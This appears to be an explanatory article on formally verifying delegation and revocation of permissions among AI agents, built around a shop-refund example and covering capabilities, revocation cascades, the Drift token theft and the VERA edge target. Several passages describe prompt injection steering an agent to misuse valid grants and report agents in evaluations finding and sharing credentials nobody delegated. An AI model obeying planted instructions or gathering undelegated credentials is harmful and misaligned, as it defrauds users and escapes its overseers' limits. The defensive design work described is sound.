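# Formal verification of delegated authority and its revocation in AI agent systems

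## Capabilities, delegation and what formal verification means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending an email, querying a database or moving money. An agent needs permissions to act for a user, and agents that divide a task among themselves also pass some of those permissions to other agents, to tools and to services run by other companies. The user will eventually want to withdraw these permissions. Formal verification uses mathematical proof or an exhaustive computer search to establish that a system has a stated property in every situation that a model of the system covers, whereas a test covers only the situations that somebody tried. For agents' permissions, the properties of most interest are that no agent can do more than the user allowed and that no agent can keep using a permission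 after the user has withdrawn it.

A principal is any user, agent or service that can hold and use permissions. Delegation is one principal giving another some of its permissions, and revocation is the withdrawal of that grant. The policy determines what then happens to any grants that depended on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as more than splitting up a task, because it also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. One of the paper's cases is the orchestrator, an agent that hands parts of a job to sub-agents. The paper warns that each agent in a long chain may act as an "unthinking router" and pass a small mismatch of intent on to the next.

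### The running example

The manager of an online shop (the user) authorises two orchestrators, agent A for returns and agent B for billing, to issue refunds, each of up to 500 dollars. Both delegate this permission to a shared refund agent, C, which delegates it to a worker agent, D, at another company. Drawing each grant as an arrow gives a delegation graph with five arrows: user to A, user to B, A to C, B to C and C to D. The user is the root of the graph, the principal from which every chain of grants starts. All refunds go through a gateway, which is ordinary software in front of the shop's payment service. The gateway is an enforcement point, a component that allows or refuses each request.

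C holds the same permission through both A and B, so it is unclear whether C should stop if the user withdraws A's grant. D runs on machines outside the shop's control, so the shop cannot delete anything from D's memory and can only refuse D's requests as they arrive.

### Access-control lists and capabilities

To tell a permitted request from a forbidden one, the gateway can keep an access-control list, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as a list of the principals authorised to have access to some object. Alternatively, the requester can present a capability, which the same paper describes as an "unforgeable ticket" and which the gateway accepts as proof of the right to use the object named in it. A capability therefore both names a resource and permits stated operations on it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) traces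 the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn on the semantics of computers that run several programs at once.

Access permissions can be drawn as a table with a row for each principal, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. An access-control list stores a column and a capability system stores a row, so textbooks often present them as two views of the same table. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, object that the table is static, whereas a real system also needs rules for how the cells change. The two designs behave differently once principals appear and disappear at run time. Whoever edits a list must keep track of every principal that might belong on it, which is why systems with lists tend to recognise user accounts and ignore individual running programs. A program that holds capabilities can start a new program and hand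 it some of them without anyone updating a central list. An orchestrator that constantly starts and discards workers is much closer to a capability system. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally proved, for a programming language, that the two are fundamentally different.

Capabilities can be revoked despite this flexibility, but not in the same way as entries on a list. An owner can remove a name from a list, but only the holder can give up a capability. Miller and colleagues describe a simple way to revoke access in capability systems, and call the conclusion many people drew, that this is impossible, a myth. Instead of giving D the refund capability itself, C gives D a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes D's messages on to the gateway. When C switches the forwarder off, D still holds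 the reference, but neither it nor any copy D has given to others can be used to reach the gateway. This works only if every message to the gateway passes through the forwarder.

On a single machine, the operating system can protect capabilities from forgery. When a capability passes between companies, it is sent as a token, a string of data that the receiving service can check. The token can be copied, so it matters who may use a copy. OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for giving an application limited access to a service on a user's behalf. Its usual token is a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as one that any party that holds it can use. If C sends D a bearer token for issuing refunds and the token ends up in D's log files, anyone who reads those files can issue refunds.

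*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a token bound to its holder. The issuer ties the token to a public key, and the holder signs a new proof for every request with the matching private key. The signature covers the type and address of the request, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token, and the server refuses the request if any of these fails to match. A stolen token is therefore useless without the private key. The standard does not protect against hostile code that runs inside the legitimate client and can use its key. An agent that follows an instruction planted in an email poses much the same problem, because its request carries a valid signature.

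### Permission and authority

Revoking an agent's permission does not always stop the agent from doing what the permission allowed. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission, because authority includes everything a principal can bring about, directly or through others. (*Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" differently, to mean the ability to access a resource.) A small program in Koepe (2019), *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, also shows permission without authority. One object holds a reference to another, and so has permission to call it, but its own code never changes anything there. In the shop, if C revokes its grant to D but still issues a refund whenever D asks for one, D has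 lost its permission but still has the authority to cause refunds through C.

An analyst can bound authority from the arrangement of permissions alone by assuming that every program does whatever its permissions allow. This analysis can reliably rule out some authority, but otherwise shows only that a program might have it. Miller and Shapiro point out that taking the behaviour of some programs into account gives a tighter bound. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) turns these informal notions into definitions for a small object-oriented language. Nobody can yet describe the behaviour of a large language model precisely enough for the tighter analysis, so it is prudent to assume that agents A to D will do whatever their permissions allow, and to rely on known behaviour only in components such as the gateway.

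### The confused deputy

A program that holds permissions from several sources can use the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there wrote debugging output to any file the user named. It also had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler, the deputy of the title, held permissions from two sources and had no way to specify that only the user's should apply to this file. Hardy's remedy is to have the user pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which both identifies the file and authorises writing to it.

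Agent C is also a deputy with two masters. If its request to the gateway contains only an amount and an account number, the gateway cannot determine whether C is acting on A's grant or B's, which matters once the user has withdrawn one of them. Including the grant in the request removes that ambiguity. However, according to Koepe's summary, Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities cannot prevent all confused deputy attacks.

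### Why the check sits outside the model

None of this helps if a refund can bypass the gateway. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because any remembered result must be updated when authority changes. A gateway that checks D once and stores the answer for an hour may keep paying refunds for most of an hour after the revocation.

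A language model instructed to issue refunds only while the permission is valid cannot reliably check the permission itself. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) explains that the developer's instructions, the agent's stored memories and the output of its tools all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the units of text that it processes. A claim of authority inside an email is part of that text, written by whoever sent the email, and the model cannot verify it from the text alone. Planting such text is known as prompt injection. Leong concludes that checks which must hold however the model behaves have to sit outside it. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and its revised version withdraws several earlier claims, but this part of the argument does not depend on the disputed measurements.

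*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explicitly assumes complete mediation for agents. The model must reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor, and the monitor must decide one request at a time, so software that issues parallel tool calls has to put them in some order. A test harness that checks every call before executing it satisfies this assumption, but an agent with an unmonitored web browser violates it. If D can log in to the payment provider's website with a saved password, it can bypass the gateway, so a proof about the gateway provides little assurance.

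### What a proof covers

The proof covers the mechanism around the agents, which consists of the gateway and the rules for granting and revoking authority, and treats the models' choices as arbitrary. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) expresses this with two parameters. One determines which pieces of untrusted content count as instructions and which tool call each requests, and the other fixes the steps at which the model follows them. A theorem that holds for every value of both parameters therefore holds whatever the attacker writes and however readily the model follows it. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy language and a monitor for agents' tool calls. The monitor is similarly meant to block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. The agent may request actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals.

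For the shop, such a proof could establish that the gateway never pays a refund of 501 dollars and never pays D without a valid grant. It could not establish whether the customer deserved a refund of 400 dollars. *Agenra* acknowledges that its monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy, and that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* gives an example in which the agent's plan contains a single payment, but the agent pays twice, first the attacker and then the bill. A monitor that checks each payment separately could approve both. In Leong's sandbox trials, a deputy with a valid token usually performed the deletions that the attacker wanted if they were within the token's scope.

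The properties fall into two classes, safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite run of the system can refute it. Under the simplest policy for the shop, the safety property would be that for every refund r the gateway pays at time t, amount(r) ≤ 500 and an unbroken path of live grants leads from the root to the requester at time t. Verifiers usually prove a safety property using an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. A gateway that refuses every request would satisfy the shop's safety property, which is one reason to state liveness properties too. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every valid request gets an answer or that every revocation takes effect at the gateway. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a revocation that takes effect a year later would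 still satisfy the property. Requiring revocation to take effect within five seconds makes this a safety property, because observing the system for five seconds after a revocation can refute it.

Model checking is an automatic search through all reachable states of a finite model. Suppose each of the five grants is live, revoked with the notice still on its way to the gateway, or revoked with the notice delivered. Suppose also that there is one refund request, which is absent, waiting, or checked but not yet paid. The model then has at most 3⁶ = 729 states, which a computer can easily search. If the property fails, the model checker prints the steps that lead to the failure: the gateway checks D's request, C revokes D's grant, and the gateway pays. If the property holds for five grants, that does not prove that it holds for fifty.

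A machine-checked proof can cover delegation graphs of any size. A person writes the argument, usually with some automated help, and a program such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean verifies every step. The argument is typically by induction. If the invariant holds before anyone has granted anything, and every operation (granting, delegating, revoking, paying) preserves it, then it always holds. Writing such a proof takes far more work than model checking, and the program cannot detect when someone has formalised the wrong property.

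SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving suits questions about individual policies. A solver takes a logical formula about numbers, strings and similar data and searches for values that make it true. Suppose C may refund at most 500 dollars, in dollars only, and D's rule is "if the currency is dollars, the amount is at most 400". To compare the rules, an engineer gives the solver the formula "D's rule allows this request and C's rule does not". A refund of 900 euros makes the formula true, so D's rule is wider than C's. If no such request existed, the solver would report the formula as unsatisfiable, which would prove that D's rule is no wider. On difficult formulas, the solver may stop without an answer.

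All of these methods can succeed on a description of the gateway while the gateway's code does something else. Refinement rules this out by proving that the code behaves only in ways the abstract specification allows. The specification might require a live path of grants at the moment of payment, while the code works with a database, network retries and cached answers. If the code fails to clear a cached answer after a revocation, it can pay when the specification forbids payment, so refinement cannot be proved. When the proof succeeds, the specification's safety properties also hold for the code. Liveness properties need a separate argument, because in the basic form of refinement a program that does nothing also counts as correct.

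## What goes wrong when delegated authority is not withdrawn

A proof about the shop's gateway is useful only if it establishes the right property, and one way to find the right properties is to study how revocation fails. Most of these failures predate AI agents. For decades, employers have failed to disable the passwords of people who leave. Agents make such lapses more frequent and more damaging, even when the model behaves well.

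### Why agents are harder to cut off than employees

When an employee leaves a company, someone in personnel updates a record and software closes the person's accounts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, contrasts this slow, centrally managed process with agents that delegate to further agents as they work. An orchestrator's short-lived workers may never appear in a central directory. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, attributes part of the difficulty to how agents run. In a conventional distributed system, the code fixes which component calls which. An agent decides this during the task, so nobody can list beforehand all the grants that a revocation may have to reach.

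The faster an agent works, the more damage it can do before a withdrawal of authority takes effect. Suppose a withdrawal takes five minutes to reach the gateway. In that time, a clerk who handles one refund every two minutes could issue two or three more, while an agent that issues one per second could issue 300, worth up to $150,000 at the shop's limit of $500 each.

Agents also outlive the session in which a user started them. Tomašev and colleagues' account of delegation includes tasks that run for days or weeks. An access token issued at the start of such a task may expire before the task ends, so developers often give the agent a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. Closing the chat window does not revoke this credential. The agent's account may outlast the agent itself. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists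 orphaned identities and dormant credentials among the risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. An agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and its operator can make many copies of it.

The last difficulty is organisational. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, starts with one organisation that governs every agent and can reach the whole system. Once several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, none of them can reach the whole system alone. The shop, for example, cannot stop D's process or find out what D has passed on.

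### Seven failures and the properties that exclude them

Suppose the manager notices that agent A is approving absurd returns and shuts it down. C and D keep processing the forty refunds from A that are still in their queues. Zhou and Zhang describe the general problem, in which a delegated agent continues after its parent has changed the plan. Shutting A down revokes nothing by itself, because A's grant to C is stored as a record at the gateway or a token in C's memory, and either one remains after A stops. Preventing this failure requires that stopping an agent also end the grant it held, and that the gateway pay a request only if every grant in the chain behind it is live. The request must identify its chain, because C's other chain, through B, is still valid.

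A revocation takes time to reach the gateway, so "live" needs a tolerance. Suppose C revokes D's grant at noon, and at ten past twelve D presents a token that it stored that morning. The signature is genuine and the token does not expire until tomorrow, so a gateway that checks only the signature and expiry will pay. D's authority is stale, meaning that D can still use it after its revocation. The matching property is that if C revokes a grant at time t, the gateway accepts nothing that relies on it after t + Δ, where Δ is a stated delay. This property limits D's requests but does not cover information D already has. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source. If D copied the customer list while it was allowed to read it, no rule at the gateway will remove the copy.

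A revocation can also miss a grant the shop didn't know about. Suppose D passes a narrower version of its token to another worker, E, at a third company. Some token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let D do this without contacting the original issuer, which South calls offline attenuation. The manager then withdraws the grants to both A and B. The shop's server marks every token it issued as revoked, but E's token is not on its list, and the gateway pays E. The property therefore has to cover every grant that depends on the withdrawn ones, including those the shop never recorded. The gateway can enforce it if E's token carries the identifiers of all the grants above it and the gateway checks each one. Alternatively, the shop can require D to register the new grant before E uses it.

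Over-revocation, or cutting off too much, is also a failure. Suppose the manager withdraws only A's grant, but the shop's server disables C altogether. Billing refunds stop, although nobody has withdrawn B's grant. VERA, a system included in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a shared agent reachable as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid. Under that policy, revoking one grant must never make the gateway refuse a request that another live chain supports. Of the seven properties, only this one rules out a gateway that refuses everything. The policy is open to argument. If the manager withdrew A's grant because somebody had taken control of C, then C should lose B's grant too.

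Authority can also grow as it passes down a chain. Suppose C means to let D issue refunds of up to 200 dollars, but D's company runs its own authorisation server, which recognises only a general "refunds" permission, so the limit is lost. Two common standards allow this. According to Zhou and Zhang, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to one another, standardise only coarse permissions. The required property is perm(g′) ⊆ perm(g) for every grant g′ made from g, where perm(g) is the set of requests that g allows. This must remain true when limits change. If the manager lowers A's limit from 500 dollars to 300, a 500-dollar grant that C had already made from A's becomes too wide. A gateway can enforce the new limit without finding and rewriting the grants further down if it tests each request against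 the current limits of every grant in the chain.

Authority can also be revoked after a request is approved but before it is carried out. The gateway approves a refund for D at 11:59 a.m. and adds it to a batch that the payment service runs at 6 p.m. C revokes D's grant at noon, but the refund is still paid. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the user withdraws approval for it. They also mention that when an acknowledgement is lost, the agent does not know whether the operation took place and may repeat it. To prevent the late refund, the gateway must check authority when it releases the batch, because that is the last moment when the shop can still withhold the payment.

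Finally, a recovery procedure can undo a revocation. Long-running software saves checkpoints, copies of its state from which it can resume after a crash. Suppose C revokes D's grant at noon, the gateway's database fails at one o'clock, and an engineer restores the eleven o'clock checkpoint. D's grant is then valid again. (Restoring D itself from an old copy does less harm, because D only recovers a token that the gateway already refuses.) The property to verify is that a grant g revoked at time t remains revoked at every later time. Anyone who wants to restore the permission must issue a new grant with a new identifier. The list of revocations must therefore be stored outside the checkpoint, or the gateway must refuse requests after a restore until it has recovered the missing entries.

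### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers took data from many companies using stolen tokens that belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to other services, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers had stolen both access tokens and refresh tokens. Google told the outlet that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

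Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the attack for Google's threat-intelligence group in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used valid tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers. They first counted records by type, then retrieved details of users and support cases, including up to 10,000 cases in one query. Afterwards they searched the data for other credentials, including passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. They deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained. The investigators found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, and their account does not involve any misbehaviour by Drift's language model.

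On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This presumably also disconnected customers whose tokens nobody had misused, which was reasonable because the company could not be sure which tokens were safe. By then, twelve days had passed since the first known misuse. The last activity that Larsen and colleagues dated was on 18 August, so the attackers may already have finished. A faster revocation mechanism would have made little difference unless somebody had detected the theft sooner and revoked the tokens then.

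The revocation also missed some of the tokens the attackers had taken. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. This resembles the missed grant to E, except that the email tokens did not descend from the Salesforce ones. Drift held permissions from several issuers, and revoking those from one issuer left the others valid.

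Cloud keys found in support cases are harder still to deal with. Nobody delegated them to Drift, so they do not appear in its delegation graph, and even a perfect cascade from the Drift grant would leave them working. Their owners had to find and replace each one, as Larsen and colleagues recommended. AI agents can also gain authority by finding credentials that nobody delegated to them. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another in the attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face during security evaluations of the agents.

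Short-lived access tokens alone might not have made the theft much less useful to the attackers, because refresh tokens are used to get new ones. Binding the tokens to a key with DPoP would have helped more, provided the attackers could not also use Drift's key.

### What standards bodies ask for

South calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem for chains of delegated tokens and says that even an ordinary OAuth bearer token can be hard to revoke. With offline attenuation, a user who revokes the first agent's access has no clear and immediate way to tell the services that accept tokens further down the chain. With the alternative, OAuth Token Exchange, an agent asks a central server for a narrower token each time it delegates. This simplifies revocation but delays every delegation. The problem is easier to manage for the shop because all refunds pass through one gateway, so only that gateway's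 list has to be kept current. If D's token also worked at ten other companies, all ten would have to be told of the revocation.

Two developing standards address that problem. The Shared Signals Framework lets services notify one another of security events in near real time, and OpenID Provider Commands lets an identity provider instruct a service to end an account's session. South suggests that such standards can carry a revocation reliably throughout an ecosystem, but recommends further precautions because nobody can guarantee timely revocation everywhere. The more cautious statement is the better basis for a design, because a notice has no effect at a service that is offline or has not implemented the standard.

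One precaution is to limit how many times an agent can use a credential, as well as how long it lasts. If D's token covers ten refunds, D can pay out at most 5,000 dollars with it, however late the revocation arrives. This works only if the gateway keeps one count for all copies of the token. It also suits payments better than data. In the Drift theft, a single query could return thousands of support cases, so limiting the number of queries would have done little to limit how much the attackers could take.

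South also wants agents to stop impersonating users. When an agent logs in with the user's own credentials, a service cannot distinguish the agent from the user, and blocking the agent may mean blocking the user. A token that names both lets the service block the agent alone. Revoking a credential may still leave the agent's registration and trust relationships in place. If the shop cancels D's token but D remains registered with the shop's server, D may be able to request another. South therefore treats removing the agent's identity from all connected systems as a separate step.

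The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on similar questions. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) followed with ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Systems should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and should record its actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

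NIST considers existing authorisation methods able to accommodate many uses of agents, and South agrees where an agent works with its user inside one organisation. But according to Biometric Update, NIST also concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it plans a practice guide with example implementations. A specification that calls authority "revocable" also has to state which derived grants must be revoked and how soon, because a proof needs both.

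### Misuse of authority that is still valid

All seven properties can hold while an agent does serious damage. If someone emails D and persuades it to refund 500 dollars to a thief's account, the gateway pays because D's grant is still valid. South similarly distinguishes between deciding which resources an agent may access and controlling how it uses that access. For instance, an agent may have legitimate access to a customer database while a separate control masks personal details before they reach the model.

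Revocation helps only once somebody has noticed the problem and decided to act. Until then, the loss depends on how much the agent was allowed to do. If D issues one fraudulent refund per second and the manager notices after an hour, the shop could lose 1.8 million dollars even if revocation then takes effect instantly. A cap of 5,000 dollars a day on D's refunds, enforced at the gateway, would limit the day's loss to that amount.

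## Specifying which agents lose authority after a revocation

When the manager withdraws A's grant to C, the gateway must determine which agents can no longer issue refunds. C still holds B's grant. D's only grant comes from C, which did not record whether it was passing on A's permission or B's. The instruction could reasonably mean stopping both C and D, only D, or neither. Anyone who wants to prove that the revocation works must first choose one of these outcomes.

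### Recursive revocation in databases

Database designers faced the same choice. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how System R, an experimental IBM database, let the creator of a table grant other users privileges such as reading or deleting rows, with the option to pass those privileges on. Under the paper's definition, revoking a grant should leave the permissions that would exist if the grant had never been made. Any later grant that depended on it must therefore also be revoked.

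A rule that preserves a user's onward grants whenever the user still holds the permission from someone else fails when grants form a loop. Suppose C, whose only grant is from A, grants the permission to D, and D grants it back to C. After A revokes its grant, C still holds D's grant and D still holds C's, so the rule lets both keep the permission even though neither has a chain of grants back to the root.

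Griffiths and Wade use timestamps to determine which grants to revoke. When a user loses a grant, the system finds the earliest remaining grant of that privilege to the user, revokes every grant of it the user made before that time, and repeats the procedure for each recipient. Suppose C granted a privilege to D at time 20, received it back from D at time 30, and then lost the grant it had originally relied on. C's earliest remaining grant dates from time 30, so the system revokes C's grant to D, and then D's grant to C.

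Timestamps also determine who loses the refund permission in the shop. Suppose A grants the permission to C at time 10, C grants it to D at time 20, and B grants it to C at time 30. If A then revokes its grant, C keeps the permission through B's grant, but D loses it because, without A's grant, C would not have held the permission at time 20. If B had made its grant at time 15 instead, D would have kept the permission.

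The original mechanism can wrongly remove D's permission if C repeats its grant. System R recorded at most one grant of a permission from one user to another with the same option to pass it on. If the user repeated the grant, System R kept the earlier timestamp. Suppose that C grants D the permission again at time 40, after receiving B's grant, and that A revokes at time 50. The system finds only C's grant of time 20, which nothing now supports, and removes it. But D should keep the permission, because B's grant would have supported C's second grant even if A had never granted anything. Keeping only the later timestamp would not help, because any grant that D made between times 20 and 40 would then appear to lack support.

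In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed by example that the mechanism could deny users privileges they ought to have. He changed it to store repeated grants as separate edges, each with its own timestamp, and proved the modified version correct. In the shop, A's revocation then removes C's grant made at time 20 and leaves the one made at time 40. If C itself revokes D's permission, both grants are removed. *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, points out that one revoke command covers all repetitions of a grant. Fagin could prove the modified version correct because Griffiths and Wade had defined what revocation should achieve separately from the algorithm for achieving it.

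Griffiths and Wade also noticed that their definition takes some control away from A, because whether D keeps its permission depends on whether and when B made a grant to C, which A may not know. They let users label grants to address this. If A's grant to C has a label and C passes the permission to D under the same label, D loses that grant when A revokes C's, even if C also holds the permission from B. C can still give D a separate grant based on B's. For agents, this amounts to requiring every grant to include a reference to the grant it came from.

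### Eight kinds of revocation

Which agents should lose authority also depends on the reason for the revocation. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) argues that a cascade can be very disruptive when an employee merely changes jobs. The employee no longer needs the old privileges, but colleagues who received privileges from that employee still need them, and someone would have to grant them all again. The paper adds a form of revocation that does not cascade. The same problem arises when an orchestrator finishes its part of a job before its workers finish theirs.

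Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain a classification of these choices that Åsa Hagström and colleagues published in 2001. It has three dimensions with two options each, which gives eight schemes:

- Propagation is how far the revocation spreads. A local revocation affects only C, while a global one also affects those to whom C passed the permission.
- Dominance concerns C's grants from other principals. A weak revocation leaves them alone. A strong one also removes those whose grantors depend on the revoker. A could not remove B's grant in this way, but the manager could, because B's authority comes from the manager.
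- Resilience is whether the revocation lasts. If A simply deletes its grant, anyone with the right to do so can grant C the permission again a moment later. If A issues a negative authorisation, an explicit denial, it overrides new grants to C until someone withdraws it.

In a system that requires a chain of grants from the root, a local revocation needs an extra step to repair the chain. If C loses its permission but D is meant to keep the one it got from C, D's chain has a gap. In one of Cramer and Casini's examples, the resource owner revokes locally and the system fills the gap with a new grant directly from the owner to the agent below the revoked one. Without such a grant, a gateway that checks chains would refuse D.

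Negative authorisations in Bertino and colleagues' model block a user's existing permissions without deleting them. Removing the negative authorisation restores those permissions. This is useful if the manager wants to suspend C during an investigation, but it conflicts with the property that a revoked grant never becomes valid again. A specification that includes both negative authorisations and this property therefore has to treat suspension and revocation as different operations.

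Cramer and Casini find faults in the definitions of the eight schemes, including a case where the result depends on which of two actions happens first. Suppose the manager has authorised both A and B directly, A is about to grant B the same permission, and the manager is about to revoke A's permission by strong global deletion. If the manager acts first, B keeps its permission. If A acts first, B loses both A's grant and the manager's. Nobody else has granted anything to A, so a strong revocation should have the same effect here as a weak one, which would leave the manager's grant to B in place. Agents that issue grants within milliseconds of each other could run into this problem often, and a test that always sent the messages in the same order would miss it.

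They also argue that a revocation cannot be both weak and resilient, since a weak revocation leaves other principals' grants in place and a resilient one must override them. To avoid further faults of this kind, they state four general properties that any set of revocation schemes should have and construct definitions that satisfy all four. Designers of agent systems could do the same before writing an algorithm.

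### The edge target

For agents that several orchestrators share, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for the policy that one live chain of grants from the root is enough, which they call disjunctive authority. Write reach(G) for the set of principals that such chains reach in a delegation graph G, and G∖{e} for the same graph without the grant e. The agents that should lose authority when someone revokes e, which Liu and colleagues call the target, are

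T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G∖{e}).

This set contains exactly the reachable agents for which every chain from the root uses e. If an agent v is in the set, a chain reached v before the revocation and none does afterwards, so every chain to v must have used e. Conversely, if v is reachable and every chain to v uses e, removing e breaks all of them, so v is in reach(G) but not in reach(G∖{e}). A program can compute the set by searching the graph from the root twice, once with e and once without it, in time proportional to the total number of agents and grants.

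The table below gives the target for each grant in the shop, along with two common shortcuts. A tree cascade removes the grant's recipient and every agent downstream of it. A cascade within one domain does the same but only for agents that the shop runs, so it never reaches D.

| Grant revoked | Agents that should lose authority | Tree cascade removes | Cascade within the shop removes |
|---|---|---|---|
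| User to A | A | A, C, D | A, C |
| User to B | B | B, C, D | B, C |
| A to C | none | C, D | C |
| B to C | none | C, D | C |
| C to D | D | D | none |
| A to C and B to C together | C, D | C, D | C |

If the manager revokes A's grant to C, a tree cascade stops two agents that B still authorises. This is over-revocation. Liu and colleagues use "under-revocation" for the opposite error, in which agents wrongly keep authority. A tree cascade is exact when each agent has only one grantor, and at least one proposed identity system for agents, the Agent Passport System, assumes this. The domain-limited cascade fails to stop D in the last two rows. Liu and colleagues consider this failure realistic because many systems administer revocation separately in each domain. In OAuth, for example, each server revokes the tokens it issued.

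Even when the target is empty, the gateway should still refuse any request that relies on A's revoked grant. The target can also depend on the limits of each grant. If A had allowed C refunds of up to 500 dollars and B only 300, C should no longer be able to refund 400 dollars after A's grant is revoked. The calculation gives this result if it includes only the grants that permit the request. For a 400-dollar refund, it excludes B's grant, so C and D lose the authority to make it when A's grant is revoked.

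The edge target can also differ from Griffiths and Wade's rule. If C made its grant to D before it received B's, their rule removes D's permission when A revokes. The edge target keeps that permission because a chain now runs through B, regardless of the order of the grants. The edge target is easier to compute and does not depend on the clocks of different companies, but it lets B's later grant support C's grant to D, which B may not have known about. A designer who objects to that can require each grant to name its source.

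### Revoking several grants at once

In the last row of the table, revoking A's grant and B's grant together leaves C and D without any chain from the root, although revoking either grant alone removes nobody. A server that computes each revocation's target separately and combines the results would therefore wrongly remove nobody. For a set R of revoked grants, the correct target is reach(G) ∖ reach(G∖R), which can be larger than the union of the individual targets.

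The error comes from calculating both targets from the same outdated graph. If the server removes A's grant, updates the graph and only then calculates the effect of revoking B's, it correctly finds C and D. Two servers that each handle one revocation from their own copy of the graph can still make the mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that an organisation responding to an incident is likely to revoke several grants to one agent at once, by withdrawing a set of keys or rolling back a policy.

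To measure how often the union is incomplete, they generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents, in which many agents had several grantors, and sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants to the same agent. The union omitted at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases. The number omitted averaged 0.24 over all cases and never exceeded five, but even one omitted agent can keep paying refunds. The percentage depends on how they generated the graphs, so it does not predict the rate in real systems.

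### What the VERA study measured

A company that cannot see the whole delegation graph cannot apply even a correct specification of which agents lose authority. VERA gives an outside service evidence it can check without asking a central server. The organisation that runs the grantor signs each grant and each revocation. The organisation that runs an agent also signs a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted, and the participating organisations jointly sign a roster of all principals that had authority before the revocation.

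Whoever announces a revocation divides the roster into agents that lose authority and principals that keep it. For each principal that keeps authority, the announcement includes a signed chain from the root that contains no revoked grant. For each agent that loses authority, it includes a signed list of the grants made to that agent, and any grant on the list that is still live must come from another agent that also loses authority. In the example, the shop revokes both grants to C. C loses its authority because those are the only grants on its list, and D loses its authority because the only grant on its list, though still live, comes from C. The user, A and B keep their authority.

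The division cannot be wrong if these checks succeed. If an agent in the losing group still had a live chain from the root, that chain would have to include a live grant from a principal outside the group to an agent inside it, because the root is outside the group. The receiving agent's list would include that grant, and the check would fail. This argument requires the lists to be complete. Otherwise, a dishonest issuer could leave out B's grant and make it look as though C had lost all its support.

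Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on workflows in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They wrote seven fixed families of workflow and a grid of 18 customer-support cases, which made 25 combinations of workflow and input. They ran each combination 20 times, which gave 500 recorded runs and 2,000 signed grants across 20 simulated organisations. Thirteen of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one grantor, and eight contained an agent shared between organisations.

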